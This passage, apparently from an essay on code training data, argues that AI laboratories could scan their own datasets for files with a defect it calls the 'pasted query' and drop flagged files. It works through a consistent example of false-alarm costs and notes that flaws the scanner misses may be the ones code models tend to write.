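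Laboratories could avoid both bottlenecks by scanning their own training data. They don't need a maintainer's permission to drop a file, and they can tolerate far more false alarms than a maintainer can. Suppose 5% of a million files contain the pasted query, and a model flags 80% of those, along with three clean files for each defective one it catches. Removing every flagged file would cut the load from 5% to 1.2%, but would also remove about 13% of the clean files. No group of volunteers could work through those 120,000 false reports, but a laboratory could drop the files without reading them. Flaws the scanning model misses would stay in the dataset, and these may be the same ones that code models tend to write.
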